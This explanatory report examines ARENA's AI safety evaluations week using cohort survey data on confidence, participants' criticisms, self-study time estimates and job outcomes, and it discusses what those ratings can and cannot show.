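Access to models is another difference. AISI has received non-public tools and details of safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI, and it tests some models before their release. Companies give this access voluntarily, and AISI has no legal power to make them share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. About two weeks later, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited reports that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models.

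## What do participants gain, and what do they find missing?

ARENA asks participants to rate the evaluations week as a whole and publishes no separate scores for exercise set 3.3, so the ratings also cover writing the questions and building agents. Participants score their own skill from 1 (a complete beginner) to 10 (a complete expert) in surveys before the first day and on the last day. In each iteration from the fifth to the eighth, they rated themselves much higher at the end.

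| Iteration | Participants | Confidence in evaluations | Confidence in designing one | Estimated self-study time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | 28 | 3.9 to 7.5 | 4.2 to 9.0 | 1.3 weeks |
| ARENA 6.0 | 27 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 5.2 to 8.7 | 1.5 weeks |
| ARENA 7.0 | 29 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 6.4 to 9.3 | 1.6 weeks |
| ARENA 8.0 | 26 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 5.0 to 8.1 | 1.3 weeks |

The last column shows how long participants thought they would have needed to learn the week's material equally well on their own. The sixth cohort's starting confidence in evaluations, 4.2, is slightly uncertain because ARENA gives it as 3.9 in a second passage. The fifth cohort's figure was 3.9, so ARENA probably reused the older text without updating it.

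Participants finished each of these iterations more confident in evaluations than in interpretability or reinforcement learning. In the eighth cohort, final confidence averaged 7.3 for evaluations, 6.3 for interpretability and 6.0 for reinforcement learning. ARENA called the 7.3 the highest final score of any technical week, but that ranking excludes the optional opening week, after which confidence in the basics of neural networks was 8.0.

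The 2024 ratings don't belong in the table because ARENA used a seven-point scale that year and reported only a final figure for confidence in designing evaluations (6.0 out of 7), so a rise can't be calculated and compared with later years. The self-study estimate was 1.6 weeks, similar to later years.

### Criticisms and ARENA's replies

Only 12 of the 33 participants in 2024 returned the feedback form for the evaluations week. They gave it 4.9 out of 7 for enjoyment and 5.0 for usefulness. They particularly liked testing agents for dangerous abilities and the first day's work on threat models. Their most common complaint was bugs in the exercise code, which ARENA said were sometimes unavoidable in new material. ARENA also planned to shift from manual prompting towards infrastructure and agents.

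After the fifth iteration, in spring 2025, ARENA listed the evaluations section as an area to improve. Participants had found it the easiest part to work through on their own, and they said days 3.1 and 3.4 needed work. This is the closest ARENA has come to publishing an assessment of individual exercise sets. Participants may have had fewer complaints about day 3.3, but ARENA did not publish their comments, so the lack of any mention of it is weak evidence.

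For the next iteration, ARENA rewrote its agents material to run on Inspect, which it now considered the industry standard for evaluations. The phrase "within Inspect" in that iteration's topic list reflected this change, and participants now used the library in both halves of the week. ARENA presented the rewrite as part of keeping up with the field and did not connect it to the complaints about day 3.4.

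The eighth cohort's criticisms, from June 2026, were more specific. According to ARENA, participants often found the exercises less polished than those of earlier weeks and got less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. They also thought the pace could be tighter in places. Some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. ARENA doesn't say how many people made each point. Several of the critics said ARENA should keep the week.

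The lack of feedback is partly due to the subject itself, since a faulty evaluation can still return a plausible score. A teaching assistant can spot a flawed question by reading it, but that takes longer than checking whether a program works.

Participants also asked for help with baselines and statistical significance. This gap is harder to excuse, since both can be taught directly. A baseline is a score for comparison, such as that of random guessing or a human expert. A significance test shows whether chance could easily explain a difference like the one between 20% and 25% in the power-seeking example.

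ARENA called these points areas for refinement, but the improvements it listed after the eighth iteration include no change to the evaluations week. It is considering bookable one-to-one sessions with teaching assistants and afternoon drop-ins, mainly for the hardest days of the interpretability and reinforcement learning weeks. Extra time with an assistant might be at least as useful in the evaluations week, when participants can't tell whether they are on track.

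The evaluation case studies that ARENA advertised for the ninth iteration could help if they show learners why one test was convincing and another wasn't. But ARENA planned them before the eighth iteration began, so they were not a response to that cohort's complaints. The ninth iteration ended on 6 November 2026, and ARENA does not seem to have published its results yet.

### Confident, but not keen

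Only one of the eighth cohort's 26 participants named evaluations as their favourite part of the curriculum. Across the four iterations in the table, 9 of 110 participants chose evaluations, while 40 chose interpretability, 28 chose reinforcement learning and 13 chose the optional opening week.

The question allowed only one answer, so a week that everyone ranked second would have received no votes. Still, the week with the fewest votes surprisingly left people more confident than the two most popular weeks did. The most likely explanation is that the material is easier. Running a question set in Inspect takes little mathematics, and a competent programmer can get a result on the first day. People may enjoy that less than coming to understand something difficult. One member of the eighth cohort said the day spent building GPT-2, an early language model, felt like months of learning in a few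 hours.

If that is right, we can't use the confidence scores to rank the weeks by how well ARENA teaches them. A participant may give themselves a 7 in evaluations and a 6 in reinforcement learning only because they expect less of someone who is "good at evaluations".

### What the ratings can show

The rise within each cohort is too large to be explained by chance differences in who attended. ARENA doesn't publish how much individual answers varied, but if the changes in people's ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, a fairly wide spread on this scale, the standard error of the average change for 27 people would be 2/√27, or about 0.4 points. Measured confidence in evaluations rose by between 2.8 and 3.6 points.

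Comparisons between cohorts are much less reliable. If the final ratings had the same spread, two cohorts of this size could easily differ by a point by chance. The rise from 7.0 in the sixth cohort to 7.9 in the seventh is therefore weak evidence that ARENA taught the week better in January 2026 than in September 2025. The gain in design confidence shrank from 4.8 points in the fifth cohort to 2.9 in the seventh, but the seventh cohort started at 6.4 and could have gained at most 3.6.

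More seriously, these ratings measure confidence, and nobody checked them against people's work. The eighth cohort rated its ability to design an evaluation at 8.1 out of 10, yet some of its members wanted to be told what makes an evaluation good. Those members may have given themselves low marks, but people can also feel sure of the mechanics (load the questions, choose a solver, run the task) and have little idea whether the result is worth anything. ARENA could test this by counting how many planted faults, such as wrong answer labels, participants find in an evaluation before and after the week.

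ARENA describes self-assessment as an imperfect measure of improvement. Some of the sixth cohort said they had not known enough at the start to see what they were missing. If they rated themselves too highly then, they gained more than the survey shows. So ARENA began asking participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. The seventh cohort split roughly evenly between those who thought their ratings had been too high, too low and about right. In the eighth, most people thought their ratings had been about right, a sizeable minority thought they had been too low, and two thought they had been too high. That would make the eighth cohort's measured gains slightly too large, if anything. This check is limited because it also relies on self-assessment.

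There is also no control group. ARENA selected the eighth cohort with a coding test and interviews, and eight of the 26 participants already had work or research experience in AI safety. People like that would probably have learned a good deal about evaluations in five weeks without the course. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would make a useful comparison, but ARENA has published no survey of them. The reports don't show how much participants remember later, because the final survey comes only a week after the evaluations week ends.

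### Could they have learned it alone?

The eighth cohort estimated that the evaluations material would have taken 1.3 weeks to learn on their own, compared with one week in London. By that estimate, the teaching saved them about a day and a half. They estimated 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning, a saving of more than two weeks. Evaluations had the lowest estimate in every iteration in the table, tied with the opening week in the seventh.

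These are guesses by people who had just learned the material, which tends to look easier in hindsight. They also cover the whole week, so we can't tell from them how long 3.3 takes. But the pattern makes sense for a course built around a well-documented library. Inspect's guide is free and explains each component with examples. A good programmer can look up how to write a scorer, and an assistant in the room only makes this a little faster.

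If so, ARENA should spend less classroom time on Inspect's functions and more on critiquing participants' evaluations. A learner can look up what a standard error is in the documentation, but not whether question 40 is ambiguous or the honest option is always the longest. Pairs could swap question sets and look for ways a model could score well without having the property the test is meant to measure. That would also provide some of the feedback the eighth cohort missed.

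Participants may also have given a short estimate because they hadn't yet noticed how an evaluation can mislead. If so, 1.3 weeks is the time needed to get the software working, and it leaves out the harder task of learning to judge evaluations. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, and both could be true. In either case, more practice in judging evaluations would be a better use of the week than more practice in running them.

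The estimate also assumes that people would finish. One member of the eighth cohort said ARENA helped mainly by providing the structure and motivation to do the work at all, more than by speeding it up. A fifth-cohort participant had tried the material at home and was losing momentum after a week. Some people finish it alone. Zhang (2026), in *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, rated the experience 9 out of 10 for usefulness and enjoyment, and complained only that the order of the sections was sometimes confusing and that studying alone could be isolating. This account may not be typical, because Zhang is a software engineer who had encountered machine learning during a master's degree, and people who give up rarely write about it.

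ARENA has responded by putting more effort into learners outside London. After the fifth iteration, it said its limited resources would do more good if spent on them than on "chasing marginal gains" in the bootcamp, and it planned lecture recordings, walkthroughs of key exercises and guidebooks for teaching assistants elsewhere.

Local groups can provide company and deadlines. AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* describes a free programme that runs for 14 Saturdays from November 2026 to March 2027. Up to 12 people per session work through the ARENA sections most relevant to their goals, and an instructor helps when they get stuck. That may be enough support for a week that participants say they could nearly have managed alone.

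### Jobs after the course

Six of the eighth cohort's 26 participants finished with full-time jobs in AI safety due to start within four months. All six had their offers before the course began, according to ARENA. So had most of the eight people with confirmed positions after the fifth iteration. Four people had such positions after the fourth iteration and four after the sixth, while ARENA reported none for the seventh.

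ARENA says two members of the eighth cohort were in hiring processes that came about directly because they were based at the bootcamp and its shared office. But those participants had also studied other subjects, completed a project, heard careers talks and eaten lunch with people from AI safety organisations, so no one can say what a few days with Inspect contributed. ARENA also doesn't report how many of the jobs involve evaluations.

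ARENA's alumni include engineers at AISI, METR and Apollo Research, all of which use Inspect. But ARENA gives no numbers or dates for them, and some may have attended before the evaluations week existed.
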